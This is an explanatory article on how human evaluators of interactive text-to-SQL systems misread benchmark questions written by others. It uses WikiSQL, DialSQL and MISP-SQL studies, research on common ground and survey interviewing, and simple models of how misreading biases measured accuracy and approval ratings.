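# When human evaluators of interactive AI systems misread the test questions, and what that does to measured performance

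## Testing an interactive system with questions someone else wrote

Interactive AI systems ask their users for help. For instance, a program that turns English questions into database queries may ask the user whether it has picked the right column before it fetches an answer. To measure how well such a system works, researchers usually recruit people to act as users and give them questions from an existing collection. These evaluators did not write the questions and do not always know what the writers meant. An evaluator who misreads a question gives the system wrong replies, so the measured accuracy partly reflects the misreading.

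One such question is "name the city for kanjiža", which *Model-based Interactive Semantic Parsing* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2019) singles out after testing its system, MISP-SQL, with people. The evaluators could see the question and the table's column names, but not its rows. Kanjiža is a town in northern Serbia, and in the table it counts as an "Urban Settlement". An evaluator who hasn't heard of the town can't work that out from the column names. If the system correctly asks whether the "Urban Settlement" column is relevant, the evaluator could reasonably answer "no" because the question mentions a city, and that answer would steer the system away from the correct result.

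### From a question to a query

A database keeps its records in tables. A query is an instruction for getting something out of them, in a formal language, most often SQL. The question about Kanjiža comes from WikiSQL, a large collection of questions about Wikipedia tables. Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Seq2SQL*, introduced the collection with an example from a table of Canadian Football League (CFL) draft picks:

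| Pick # | CFL Team | Player | Position | College |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Hamilton Tiger-Cats | Connor Healy | DB | Wilfrid Laurier |
| 28 | Calgary Stampeders | Anthony Forgone | OL | York |
| 29 | Ottawa Renegades | L.P. Ladouceur | DT | California |
| 30 | Toronto Argonauts | Frank Hoffman | DL | York |

The question is "How many CFL teams are from York College?" and the matching query is `SELECT COUNT CFL Team FROM CFLDraft WHERE College = "York"`. The query selects the rows with York in the College column and counts the entries in their CFL Team column. The answer is 2.

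To turn an English question from WikiSQL into a query, a text-to-SQL system must choose a column to report, decide whether to count or otherwise summarise the entries, and set the conditions that rows have to meet. Zhong and colleagues gave their system the question and the column names (the schema) but no table contents, which they note may be inaccessible for privacy reasons. The York question is manageable with only this information because it contains the word "College", but "Kanjiža" appears without such a label.

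Systems of that period got many of these choices wrong, so researchers built systems that ask the user. *DialSQL* (Gur, Yavuz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that begins with the question "What are the countries that joined the NATO before 2004?" The first draft of the query counts the countries instead of listing them, and it looks for a joining date equal to 2004. The system asks the user to confirm that they want the total number of results. The user says no and, offered an average or all the results, picks all the results. The system then asks whether the date of joining is 2004. The user says no again and picks a date of joining before 2004 over a date of invitation before 2004, which makes the query correct. The user can answer every time from the wording of the question, without knowing any SQL.

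MISP-SQL asks yes/no questions built from templates such as "Does the system need to consider any conditions about", followed by a column name. The parser, which writes the query, assigns a probability *p* to each piece, and the system asks about a piece only when *p* falls below a threshold (0.95 in the WikiSQL tests with people). After a "yes" it moves on. After a "no" it offers the parser's next guess, up to three alternatives, and if the user rejects all four candidates it returns to the first. The harm from a mistaken "no" therefore depends on the user's later answers. If an evaluator wrongly rejects "Urban Settlement" and then rejects every alternative, the query stays as it was, but if they accept another column, the query searches the wrong column.

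### The parties to a test

Every test of this kind has a question author (the person or procedure that produced the question), an evaluator who plays the user, the system being tested, and a gold answer, which is the query or result that the benchmark counts as correct. The author's intent is whatever the author wanted to find out, including anything not stated in the question.

In ordinary use, the person who asks a question also answers the system's follow-up questions. An official who asks a database about Kanjiža knows that it is a town and why she is asking, and she answers from that knowledge. Yao and colleagues' formal description of interactive systems likewise has a single user who has an intent, asks a question based on it, and replies to any requests for clarification. In their experiment with people, as they point out, the evaluators who replied to the system had not written the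 questions, so they worked from the wording and the column names.

A confirmation question is worth asking only if the user knows something the system does not, and an evaluator with an assigned question may have little to add beyond a better grasp of English. Yao and colleagues argue that interaction could in principle clear up many of the hardest WikiSQL questions "if the users have a clear and consistent intent in mind". Giving evaluators questions that someone else wrote removes that condition. Evaluators then sometimes give false feedback, a reply that is wrong relative to what the question's writer meant, even though it may fit the evaluator's own reading.

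Researchers can also replace people with a program, called a simulated user. Gur and colleagues' program compares each suggestion with the gold query and confirms or rejects it accordingly, so its answers are never based on a misreading of the question. Real users don't have the gold query, though, and Yao and colleagues measured larger gains with simulated users than with human ones.

### How WikiSQL came about

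WikiSQL pairs 80,654 questions with queries over 24,241 tables. The question author had little say in what to ask, because Zhong and colleagues started from the queries. They removed small and messy tables, and a program composed six queries at random for each remaining table. It picked a column to report, sometimes added a count, maximum or minimum, chose columns for the conditions and filled in suitable values. It kept only queries that returned something and dropped any condition that didn't change the result.

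A template then turned each query into a crude English question. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, saw the crude question and the first four rows of the table, then rephrased the question. Two more workers judged whether the paraphrase meant the same thing as the crude question. A paraphrase passed if at least one of them approved it and it differed from the crude question by more than ten character edits.

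This process could easily lose meaning. The worker who wrote the paraphrase and the two who checked it could all see the crude question, so they were not well placed to notice when the paraphrase alone no longer pointed to a particular column. The edit requirement also pushed the wording, including the column names, further from the original. Something like this probably happened with Kanjiža. Even the York question shows signs of it. The players, not the teams, are from York, and a football fan who wanted to know the answer would hardly phrase it that way.

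Nobody needed the answers to these questions, so "intent" is an odd word for what an evaluator gets right or wrong. An evaluator "understands" a question insofar as their replies agree with the random query it came from. The word is still worth keeping because researchers score the system against that query. But the query may not match what the English says. Hwang, Yim and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Exploration on WikiSQL with Table-Aware Word Contextualization*, note that meanings could change in paraphrasing and suspect that this caused some of the errors in the gold answers.

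Kanjiža is not an isolated case. In *What It Takes to Achieve 100% Condition Accuracy on WikiSQL*, Yavuz, Gur and colleagues (2018) sorted 100 random questions by what it takes to find the right columns for the conditions. In 59 of them, the column name appeared in the question, close to its value. Eleven required outside knowledge. For example, "Name the callback date for amway arena" requires knowing that Amway Arena is an audition venue. Eight were so ambiguous that even outside knowledge would hardly help a person choose with confidence. Some questions fell into more than one category, and Yavuz and colleagues put the combined share of questions that were ambiguous or needed outside knowledge at about 17%. This is one team's judgment on a small sample, but roughly one question in six is a lot when researchers are comparing systems that differ by a few percentage points.

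Another criticism of the method, made in *Don't paraphrase, detect! Rapid and Effective Data Collection for Semantic Parsing*, is that systems trained on paraphrases of machine-made questions often do poorly on real data, because the training examples differ from those that occur in real use.

### Why researchers reuse these questions anyway

Most studies that had people evaluate systems of this kind up to 2019 took their questions from existing datasets, by Yao and colleagues' account. There are good reasons for it, and the most practical is that somebody has already worked out the answers. Given a gold query, a computer can do the marking: run the system's query, run the gold query, and compare. Zhong and colleagues call the result execution accuracy,

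Acc_ex = N_ex / N,

where N is the number of questions and N_ex the number of queries that return the correct result. They also report how often the system's query matches the gold query exactly, because a wrong query can hit the right result by luck. The exact match has the opposite fault, since it penalises a correct query that happens to list its conditions in a different order. Either way the marking costs almost nothing. If evaluators make up their own questions, someone has to write a gold query for each one afterwards, or else take the evaluator's word for it that the answer was right.

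Existing questions also let researchers decide how hard the test is. Yao and colleagues drew 100 random examples for each parser they tested, some from WikiSQL and some from Spider, a collection with more complex queries that may combine several tables. People who write their own questions also choose the difficulty, and may well keep the questions simple. Yao and colleagues consider this loss of control a drawback of self-composed questions that a larger study could make up for.

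Shared test questions also let researchers compare systems. Hwang and colleagues compared their system with nine earlier ones on the same WikiSQL test set of 15,878 questions. Execution accuracy rose from 35.9% for a 2017 baseline to 89.6% for their best version in 2019. Newer systems have long since overtaken all of these, but no one could have made this comparison if each team had tested its system on questions its own evaluators made up.

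*BIRD-INTERACT* (2025) is a benchmark for text-to-SQL systems that converse with the user. Like WikiSQL, it builds each item from a written question and a gold query, but it adds notes on what is ambiguous in the question. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) uses items from it to test how well systems ask for clarification, with a simulated user supplying the missing information. The study keeps only items the system can solve once it has every clarification, so a failure points to poor questioning rather than poor SQL. The notes improve on WikiSQL by recording what the wording leaves open. Some concern a vague purpose, some a choice about how to write the SQL, and some a missing piece of domain knowledge, which is roughly where Kanjiža would fit. But the intent still comes from whoever made the item, and the simulated user is a program that replies from the notes.

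### Misreading and other sources of wrong replies

Evaluators can also give wrong replies without misreading the question. Some click through without paying attention. Careless replies should be about as common on the NATO question as on the Kanjiža question, whereas misreadings will be more common where the wording gives little information. Other evaluators pay attention but cannot understand the system's prompts. One of MISP-SQL's templates asks whether to return "a value after any mathematical calculations" on a column, which could confuse even someone who knew exactly what the question's author wanted. The evaluators in that study were graduate students with only a rudimentary knowledge of SQL, so some may have had this difficulty.

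Evaluators can also differ in taste without misreading the question. Two people can agree that the NATO question asks for a list of countries but disagree about whether the list should include the dates they joined. Such differences have little effect on a text-to-SQL benchmark, which compares the result with a fixed answer, but they can affect ratings of a chat assistant's replies much more.

One way to separate misreading from other causes of wrong replies is to tell evaluators what the question's author meant and see whether the wrong replies stop. This should make little difference if the evaluator is careless. Yao and colleagues tried a version of this test with MISP-SQL, and accuracy rose.

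Hwang and colleagues provide evidence from a task without dialogue. They had 246 crowd workers answer 1,551 WikiSQL questions directly from the full tables, which required ordinary reading and at most some counting or adding. The workers all lived in the United States and had long records on the platform, with at least 95% of their past work accepted. They got 88.3% right after the researchers corrected the errors they found in the gold answers. Many of the workers' mistakes resembled the system's, such as taking a value from the wrong column, but one kind occurred only among the people. When a question joined several conditions with "and", workers tended to apply just one of them, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to the everyday use of "and" to mean "or". Someone who asks for the players from Serbia and Canada wants both groups, but a query based on the literal meaning of "and" returns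 only players who are from both countries. Lack of skill is a poor explanation for this mistake because the task required so little. Haste is harder to rule out, since checking one condition is quicker than checking two.

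## Theory: how intent is lost and what the loss does to a score

The crowd workers who took "and" to mean "or" were making a sensible guess about what somebody meant. People often guess like this in conversation, usually without harm because the speaker can correct them. Psychologists and survey researchers have tested what happens when the speaker is absent or not allowed to help, and their results roughly indicate which questions evaluators will misread. The effect of the misreadings on a score can then mostly be calculated, and it depends heavily on whether the evaluators correct the system or grade it.

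### Common ground

Speakers leave out whatever they think the listener can fill in. They rely for this on common ground, which Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing Ideas about Reference*, define with a deliberate loop. A proposition p is common ground for two people, A and B, when

(i) A and B have information that p and that (i).

Common ground requires more than knowing the same facts. If June tells David "the cup of coffee is for you", both have to know about the cup, and each has to be able to count on the other knowing. Some common ground is communal. Two employees of the University of Illinois can talk about "the stadium" because everyone there knows which one it is. The rest is personal and comes from what two people have seen or discussed together.

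An evaluator assigned a question has no personal common ground with its author, because the two have never dealt with each other. They have only communal common ground, which comes from belonging to the same communities, and perhaps not much of that. People in northern Serbia can take it for granted that Kanjiža is a town, but most evaluators elsewhere can't.

Listeners use common ground to choose between possible readings. Clark, Schreuder and Buttrick showed this in 1983 in two small experiments, which Clark and Bangerter describe. A student named Sam stopped people on the Stanford campus, handed them a photograph of four kinds of flowers and asked, "How would you describe the colour of this flower?" When one flower stood out slightly from the others, 55% of people described it straight away and the rest asked which flower he meant. When none stood out, only 15% answered without asking.

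For the second experiment, Sam used a photograph of Ronald Reagan, then president, beside his budget director, David Stockman. When Sam asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", 80% of people said Reagan and the rest asked which man. When Sam instead asked whether they had any idea at all who this man was, 20% said Stockman and the rest again asked which man. People used the phrasing to work out which man Sam meant.

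Most people who had little information asked for clarification. An evaluator with an assigned question cannot do this because the question's author is absent, so the evaluator has to pick a reading and continue. The people who did answer Sam also made similar guesses. If evaluators from the same community misread a question in the same way, recruiting more of them and taking a majority vote will only make the wrong reading look better supported.

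In ordinary conversation, people correct wrong guesses about meaning as they go. *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the example of Alan, who says "my dogs" to mean his feet. He and Barbara have to reach a shared belief that he means his feet before the conversation can go on. Clark and Brennan call this process grounding, which means establishing something as common ground well enough for the purpose at hand. It can take several attempts. In a recorded conversation that Clark and Bangerter discuss, Ann wants to mention a couple she knows to her friend Betty. She tries "Fords?" and then "Mrs Holmes Ford?", but Betty says "Oh yes" only when Ann tries "the cellist?". A test question is like Ann's first attempt without the exchange that followed.

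### Addressees and overhearers

In 1989, Schober and Clark tested how much this back-and-forth matters to understanding. In their task, a director told a matcher how to arrange 12 tangrams, abstract shapes that look vaguely like people. The two could talk freely but couldn't see each other's figures. Overhearers had the same figures and heard every word but couldn't speak. They did worse than the matchers, which suggests that understanding requires more than decoding the words. Some overhearers could stop and restart a tape of the conversation as often as they liked, but this didn't help them, so lack of time is a poor explanation.

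A better explanation is that the director and matcher built descriptions to suit each other. Different people called the same figure "the rice bag", "the whale", "the complacent one" and "the stretched-out stop sign". A matcher who couldn't see a whale could say so and get another description. An overhearer with the same difficulty depended on the matcher to raise it, and the pair moved on once the matcher had found the figure.

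The descriptions also become more private over time. When Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs ran the basic task in 1986, directors needed 42 words per figure in the first round and ten in the sixth, and speaking turns per figure fell from five to two. Feedback seems to drive much of this change. In a similar 1966 experiment by Krauss and Weinheimer, descriptions shrank from ten words to two when a partner responded but did not shrink when people spoke to a tape recorder.

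Speakers appear to know that outsiders are at a disadvantage. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) had directors change partners partway through the task. The directors went back to longer, more tentative descriptions when the new partner had only listened in, but kept the short ones when the new partner had been a silent but recognised member of the conversation. A question author who does not know who the evaluators will be cannot make this adjustment.

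*It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024), which applies this research to computer models of dialogue, divides overhearers into bystanders, whose presence the speaker knows about, and eavesdroppers, who listen secretly or at a later time. An evaluator who reads an assigned question is closest to a late eavesdropper, and is worse off in one respect than the overhearers in the tangram experiments. They heard the descriptions being repaired, while an assigned question usually comes with a single wording. *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion* reports earlier findings that people understand more when they overhear a dialogue than a monologue, apparently because a dialogue gives them more than one perspective on each shape.

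In other respects, evaluators have an easier task than overhearers. Experimenters use tangrams because they are hard to describe, whereas most test questions use ordinary words with settled meanings. Most of the WikiSQL questions that Yavuz and colleagues sorted named the relevant column outright, and an outsider should understand those about as well as anyone. We therefore can't assume that evaluators on a text-to-SQL test are at as large a disadvantage as the overhearers. It is safer to assume that they are at some disadvantage, at least on questions that depend on something the author left out.

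Evaluators also differ from overhearers because they take part in a conversation with the system. They can ground a reading of the test question with it, but the reading will be their own. An evaluator who mistakenly believes that "Kanjiža" belongs in another column can answer the system's every question consistently, watch it revise the query, and accept a final query that matches the misreading.

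Heller and Brown-Schmidt dispute the importance that Clark and his colleagues give to common ground. In *The Multiple Perspectives Theory of Mental States in Communication*, they argue that mutual knowledge is only part of what matters in communication. The dispute matters little here, because an evaluator who doesn't know what the question's author knew is at a disadvantage whether or not that knowledge was mutual.

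### Survey interviews with and without clarification

Survey researchers face a closely related problem, because respondents answer questions that somebody else wrote and may not understand them as the designers intended. The usual practice is standardised interviewing. As Conrad and Schober explain in *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*, interviewers must use identical words with everyone and may only probe in ways that don't steer the answer. This is meant to keep the interviewer from influencing the results, but it means that a respondent who has just bought a lamp and wonders whether it counts as furniture gets no help. In conversational interviewing, the interviewer may depart from the script and explain what the question covers.

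Schober and Conrad (1997), in *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error*, compared the two methods in a laboratory experiment. Professional telephone interviewers asked respondents questions from government surveys. The respondents answered from fictional scenarios, so the researchers could check every answer against the official definitions. Accuracy was almost perfect with either method when the scenario plainly fitted the terms of the question. When it did not, respondents were right 28% of the time in standardised interviews and 87% when interviewers could clarify. Clarification made the interviews considerably longer.

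Fictional scenarios might exaggerate the problem, since researchers can make them as awkward as they like. Conrad and Schober (2000) therefore interviewed a national telephone sample twice about their real lives. People whose second interview was conversational changed their answers more often than people whose second interview was standardised, and their reasons for changing fitted the official definitions better. Conrad and Schober concluded that misunderstandings of plain factual questions are common enough to compromise data, and that pretesting and rewording won't easily get rid of them. Interviewers who talk freely might also each push the answers in a different direction. In *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) found in a national face-to-face survey that conversational interviewing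 improved answers without much increase in these differences between interviewers.

The scenario experiment is quite similar to a test with assigned questions. In both, people work with a situation that isn't theirs and wording they didn't choose. The main difference is that the survey respondents had all the facts of the scenario and were unsure only of the question's meaning, while an evaluator who sees only column names may also lack facts. Survey interviewers can also consult official definitions. The closest equivalent for a WikiSQL question is the gold query, and explaining that to an evaluator nearly gives away the answer.

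The pattern of the errors carries over best. Wording alone was enough to convey intent in the easy cases but failed badly in the awkward ones, which an average rate of misreading would have hidden. The same is likely true of evaluators, and this pattern makes a considerable difference to the score.

### When evaluators correct the system

Suppose that a system drafts a query, asks the evaluator about it and revises it according to the replies. A computer then marks the final query against the gold answer. Five quantities describe the test:

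- *a* is the system's accuracy before any interaction.
- *s* is the chance that the evaluator shares the author's intent.
- *f* is the chance that the interaction fixes a wrong query when the evaluator shares the intent.
- *g* is the chance that the interaction fixes a wrong query when the evaluator has misread the question.
- *h* is the chance that the interaction spoils a right query when the evaluator has misread the question.

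If every evaluator shared the author's intent, all the right queries would stay right and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones would become right:

True accuracy = a + (1 − a)f

"True" here means the accuracy the system would reach with users who know what they want. In the actual test, a right query is lost when the evaluator misreads the question and the misreading does damage, which happens with probability (1 − s)h. A wrong query gets fixed with probability f or g, depending on the evaluator. So

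Measured accuracy = a[1 − (1 − s)h] + (1 − a)[sf + (1 − s)g]

In the difference between the two, the right queries contribute a(1 − s)h. The wrong ones contribute (1 − a)[f − sf − (1 − s)g], which simplifies to (1 − a)(1 − s)(f − g). Taking out the common factor gives

True accuracy − measured accuracy = (1 − s)[a·h + (1 − a)(f − g)]

The term a·h is the damage to good queries, and (1 − a)(f − g) is the loss of repairs that a better-informed evaluator would have made. As long as understanding a question makes a repair more likely (f greater than g), both terms lower the measured score. Misreading cannot inflate the score in this model, because the score depends on the gold answer and not on whether the evaluator is satisfied.

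Suppose a = 0.80, s = 0.80, f = 0.60, g = 0.05 and h = 0.15. These values, like all the others used with the two models, are invented to show how the formulas behave. Out of 1,000 questions, the system starts with 800 right and 200 wrong. If evaluators understood every question as intended, they would fix 120 of the 200 wrong answers, for a true accuracy of 0.920. If they misread one question in five, they misread 160 of the 800 that the system had right and spoil 24 of those answers, leaving 776 right. Of the 200 that the system had wrong, they understand 160 and fix 96, then fix two of the other 40 by luck. The final count is 776 + 98 = 874, a measured accuracy of 0.874.

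Researchers run these tests to find out how much interaction adds to the starting accuracy. The true gain here is 0.120, but an error of 4.6 percentage points lowers the measured gain to 0.074, which understates the benefit by more than a third.

The calculation so far assumes that misreadings are spread evenly over the questions. The survey results and the way text-to-SQL tests work both suggest that this is too optimistic. An evaluator who gets only the question and the column names lacks the same information as a system that gets only those. Both will manage the York question, and both may fail on the Kanjiža one. Misreadings should therefore be more common on the queries the system gets wrong, which are the ones where it needs the evaluator's help.

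Let *s* be 0.9 for the queries the system has right and 0.4 for those it has wrong. The average is still 0.80. The formula becomes

True accuracy − measured accuracy = a(1 − s_right)h + (1 − a)(1 − s_wrong)(f − g)

and the difference grows from 0.046 to 0.078.

| Evaluators (illustrative) | Right queries kept, of 800 | Wrong queries fixed, of 200 | Final accuracy | Gain from interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
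| All share the intent | 800 | 120 | 0.920 | 0.120 |
| One question in five misread, spread evenly | 776 | 98 | 0.874 | 0.074 |
| One question in five misread, mostly where the system is wrong | 788 | 54 | 0.842 | 0.042 |

In the last row, the measured benefit is about a third of the real benefit, although evaluators still understand 80% of the questions. Researchers therefore can't correct a score using only the average rate of understanding. They would need to know how often evaluators misread the questions that the system got wrong.

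As the system's accuracy *a* rises, there are fewer queries to repair and more to spoil. With the other values unchanged and the misreadings spread evenly, the measured gain falls to zero when *a* reaches about 0.94. Above that, a test would show interaction making the system worse. At *a* = 0.95, the measured accuracy after interaction is 0.946, while users who knew what they wanted would raise accuracy to 0.980.

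Misreading can also rank two systems in the wrong order. For example, two systems might both start at 0.90, with evaluators who understand 80% of the test questions whichever system they use. The first system asks the user many questions and has the same *f*, *g* and *h* as before. The second asks few, so it repairs less (f = 0.40) but also gives a confused evaluator less opportunity to do harm (h = 0.02). With users who share the intent, the first system scores 0.96 and the second 0.94. In the test, the first scores 0.922 and the second 0.929. A team that relied on this test would conclude that its system should ask users fewer questions, and real users would be worse off.

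### Where the correction model is likely to fail

The assumption that misreadings are spread evenly is probably the least realistic, for the reasons already given. The model also treats shared intent as all or nothing, but an evaluator may know that Kanjiža is a town without knowing which column lists towns, and so get some replies right and others wrong. A single value of *s* can represent this partial understanding on average, but it won't predict the result on a particular question.

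Another assumption is that *s* stays fixed during the interaction, but the system's questions may reveal the intent. An evaluator who reads "York" as a place might change their mind when the system asks about the column "College". This would raise the measured score, most of all for systems that ask clear questions. The reverse can also happen if the system suggests a plausible but wrong column and the evaluator accepts it.

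The value of *h* depends heavily on the design of the system. It combines the chance that the system asks about a correct piece of the query, the chance that the evaluator wrongly rejects that piece, and the chance that the rejection is not undone. In MISP-SQL, the probability threshold keeps the first chance low, and the return to the parser's first guess limits the third. A value of *h* measured for one system therefore can't be assumed for another.

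The model also assumes that someone who shares the intent never turns a correct query into a wrong one, which is doubtful when prompts are confusing. But real users would be confused by the same prompts, so these errors lower both the true and the measured accuracy and largely cancel out of the difference. Carelessness is harder to account for, because paid evaluators may be more careless than people who need the answer.

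Finally, the evaluators who do share the intent are supposed to be as good at repairs as real users. They will be better if the researchers show them more of the data than users would see. This inflates the score, an effect known as overexposure, and can offset the losses from misreading. The gold answer also has to match the author's intent. If it doesn't, the system will lose marks even when the evaluator understands the question perfectly.

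### When evaluators grade the system

Many tests have no gold answer. The evaluator reads the system's response and judges whether it is good, and the score is the share of responses that evaluators approve. Misreading works differently in these tests because the person who misreads the question also marks the response.

Let *C* be the true success rate, meaning the share of responses that satisfy the author's intent. Suppose that evaluators who share the intent approve exactly those responses, and that evaluators who have misread the question approve at some rate *d*. Then

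Measured approval = sC + (1 − s)d

and subtracting C gives

Measured approval − true success = (1 − s)(d − C)

Misreading pulls every score towards *d*, so the score is too high when *d* is greater than *C* and too low when *d* is smaller. Suppose *C* = 0.60, *d* = 0.90 and *s* = 0.80. The measured rate is 0.48 + 0.18 = 0.66, six points above the true rate. With the same evaluators, a system that succeeds 95% of the time would score 0.94, one point below its true rate.

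A high *d* is plausible. An evaluator who doesn't know what the author needed has to judge a response by what they can see, such as whether it addresses the words of the question and reads well. A response can do both and still be useless to the author. Interaction may raise *d* further, because an evaluator has good reason to approve an answer that the system has revised to suit their wrong reading.

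The effect on grades, like the effect on corrections, depends on which questions evaluators misread. Suppose they understand 90% of the questions the system answers successfully and 65% of the others, which again averages 80% when C = 0.60. Out of 1,000 questions, evaluators correctly approve 540 responses and approve another 180 on questions they have misread. The measured rate rises from 0.66 to 0.72, which doubles the overestimate from 0.06 to 0.12. Misreading concentrated on the questions the system fails therefore conceals repairs when evaluators correct the system and failures when they grade it.

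### Comparing two systems by approval

Researchers often care less about a system's score than about whether it beats another system. If *s* and *d* are the same for both systems, the term (1 − s)d cancels and the measured difference is

s(C₁ − C₂)

The better system still scores higher, but by a smaller margin. With s = 0.80 and d = 0.90 as before, true success rates of 0.70 and 0.60 become measured rates of 0.74 and 0.66, so the gap shrinks from ten points to eight.

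If a difference between two systems shrinks to *s* times its original size, detecting it takes about 1/s² times as many ratings. That is 1.56 times as many for s = 0.80 and 4 times as many for s = 0.50. The rule is approximate because the random variation in the ratings also changes slightly with the approval rates. By the standard formula for comparing two independent proportions (80% power at the 5% significance level), the example needs about 353 ratings per system if every evaluator shares the intent and about 511 if one in five doesn't, an increase of 45%. Researchers can also measure this effect directly by comparing the verdicts of the people who asked the questions with those of outsiders.

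More ratings make the estimate steadier, but they don't bring a score of 0.66 back down to 0.60. If the extra ratings come from more people judging the same few questions, they may add little precision, because people with similar backgrounds tend to misread the same questions in the same way.

The assumption that *d* is equal for the two systems deserves the most suspicion. In general the measured difference is

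s(C₁ − C₂) + (1 − s)(d₁ − d₂)

and the ranking reverses when the worse system's advantage among confused evaluators outweighs its real disadvantage. With s = 0.80, its lead in *d* has to be more than four times its deficit in *C*. That sounds like a lot, but good systems are often close together. Suppose the better system has C = 0.70 and d = 0.60, and the worse one has C = 0.65 and d = 0.90. The measured rates are 0.68 and 0.70, and the wrong system wins.

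A gap in *d* of this size could come from style alone. If one system gives short, hedged answers and the other gives long, confident ones, the long ones will impress an evaluator who can't tell whether they are useful. The gap could also arise because one system is better at working out unstated intent. Its answer to an odd question may be exactly what the question's author wanted but seem irrelevant to everyone else.

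This last possibility means that *d* may depend on *C*, even for two systems with the same style. Suppose that evaluators who have misread a question approve successful responses at rate *x* and unsuccessful ones at rate *y*, whichever system produced them. The measured difference between the systems is then

(C₁ − C₂)[s + (1 − s)(x − y)]

If a misreading is slight, the evaluator can still partly tell good responses from bad ones, so *x* is larger than *y* and the gap is multiplied by more than *s*. If the misreading makes correct responses look wrong, *x* is smaller than *y* and the gap is multiplied by less than *s*. With *s* = 0.80, *x* = 0.80 and *y* = 0.95, it is multiplied by 0.77. Misreading alone would reverse the order only if evaluators misread more than half of the questions and preferred the failures by a wide margin on those questions, so differences in style are a more likely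 cause of a reversed ranking.

The approval model also assumes that evaluators who share the author's intent never disagree with the author. Differences in taste, like the one over dates in the NATO list, break that assumption. If these differences lower both systems' approval at random, they shrink the gap between the systems in much the same way as misreadings do. But if most evaluators prefer longer answers and the author wanted a short one, the wrong system can score higher even when everyone has understood the question.

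## Controlled experiments: simulated users, real evaluators, and evaluators told the intent

Researchers can't see directly whether an evaluator has understood a question, but they can compare evaluators with a simulated user, which replies from the gold query. If people and the simulated user work with the same system on the same questions, the difference between their scores is a rough estimate of how much people's wrong replies lower the score. The DialSQL and MISP-SQL papers reported comparisons of this kind in 2018 and 2019. Both systems are long out of date, but the comparisons are still relevant to testing newer ones.

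### DialSQL with people and with a program

Gur and colleagues picked 100 WikiSQL questions at random. A parser called SQLNet drafted a query for each one, and DialSQL then asked about the parts it predicted were wrong. Three people worked through each question. They saw the question, the column headers and, for most prompts, five options plus "None of the above", which left the query unchanged.

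SQLNet alone produced the gold query for 58% of the questions. Interaction raised this to 75% with the simulated user but only to 65% with people, a gain of 7 points rather than 17.

People chose "None of the above" in 15% of their replies, and Gur and colleagues describe two common reasons. Sometimes DialSQL offered to replace a condition that was already correct, and the user sensibly refused. At other times, the user couldn't tell from the headers alone which column a value in the question belonged to. Only the second is a failure to understand, and Gur and colleagues don't report how often each occurred. A confused user who answers "None of the above" may miss a repair but can't spoil a correct query. A user who confidently picks the wrong option does more damage, and the 15% doesn't include those cases.

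After each exchange, the users rated how well it had gone on a scale from 1 to 3. The average was 2.86, so they seem to have felt confident. Gur and colleagues took this as a sign that people understood the prompts and could choose with confidence. They may be right about the prompts, but the same people finished ten points below the simulated user. An evaluator who has misread a question has no particular reason to feel unsure, and the ratings did little to reveal that replies were going wrong.

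The ten-point gap may not be typical. On the full development set, from which the 100 questions came, the simulated user raised accuracy by 7.7 points, from 63.2% to 70.9%, which is less than half the gain on the sample. That difference is large for a sample of 100, though chance could explain some of it, and Gur and colleagues offer no explanation. They also didn't test why people did worse than the simulated user. People may have misread the questions, answered carelessly or found the options confusing.

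### MISP-SQL with three parsers

Yao and colleagues largely followed the same design but tried three parsers. They used SQLNet again and SQLova, the much stronger WikiSQL parser that Hwang and colleagues built. They used SyntaxSQLNet for the harder questions in Spider. Three graduate students worked on each of the 100 questions per parser, and for Spider the students saw table names as well as column names.

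| Parser | User | Query match | Execution accuracy | Prompts per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLNet | None | 0.580 | 0.660 | – |
| SQLNet | Simulated | 0.770 | 0.810 | 1.800 |
| SQLNet | Real | 0.633 | 0.717 | 1.510 |
| SQLova | None | 0.830 | 0.890 | – |
| SQLova | Simulated | 0.920 | 0.950 | 0.550 |
| SQLova | Real | 0.837 | 0.880 | 0.533 |
| SQLova | Real, shown table content and gold query | 0.907 | 0.937 | 0.547 |
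| SyntaxSQLNet | None | 0.180 | – | – |
| SyntaxSQLNet | Simulated | 0.290 | – | 2.730 |
| SyntaxSQLNet | Real | 0.230 | – | 2.647 |

Query match is the share of final queries that agree with the gold query. Yao and colleagues report only this measure for Spider.

Interaction with real users improved query match for every parser, but always by less than interaction with simulated users did. The gain with real users was 45% of the simulated gain for SyntaxSQLNet, 28% for SQLNet, and only 8% for SQLova. For SQLova, interaction with real users also slightly reduced execution accuracy compared with the parser alone.

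The drop in execution accuracy from 0.890 to 0.880 is too small to show that interaction did harm. Three students answered each of 100 questions, so the drop amounts to three of 300 sessions. Query match rose by two sessions. The measures can move in opposite directions because six of SQLova's 100 draft queries returned the right result without matching the gold query, and a mistaken reply can make such a query return the wrong result. An accuracy of 0.88 on 100 questions also has a margin of error of about six points either way. The comparison with the simulated user is more informative, because the simulated user gained six points of execution accuracy on the same questions while people gained nothing.

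People scored 13.7 points lower than the simulated user on query match with SQLNet, and 8.3 points lower with SQLova. Interaction was still clearly worthwhile with SQLNet because it made so many errors that needed fixing. With SQLova, the shortfall cancelled nearly all the benefit of interaction.

Yao and colleagues attribute this to the kind of question that a strong parser still gets wrong. SQLNet failed on many questions that a person could understand by reading carefully. SQLova solved most of those, and the questions it still got wrong were often vague or contained unfamiliar names like Kanjiža, which made them hard for the evaluators too. The correction model predicts the greatest loss in this situation.

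A stronger parser also gives evaluators who misread the question more chances to reject correct parts of a query. In simulations on WikiSQL's development set, with the probability threshold at 0.8, 28.9% of the prompts with SQLova were about parts of the query that were already right, compared with 23.0% with the weaker SQLNet.

SyntaxSQLNet, by contrast, was so weak that the right alternative often wasn't among its top guesses, and even the simulated user could raise its score only to 0.290. Understanding a question perfectly doesn't help much when the parser doesn't offer the right answer. The gap between people and the simulated user was therefore fairly small, but that is weak evidence of how well people understood the Spider questions.

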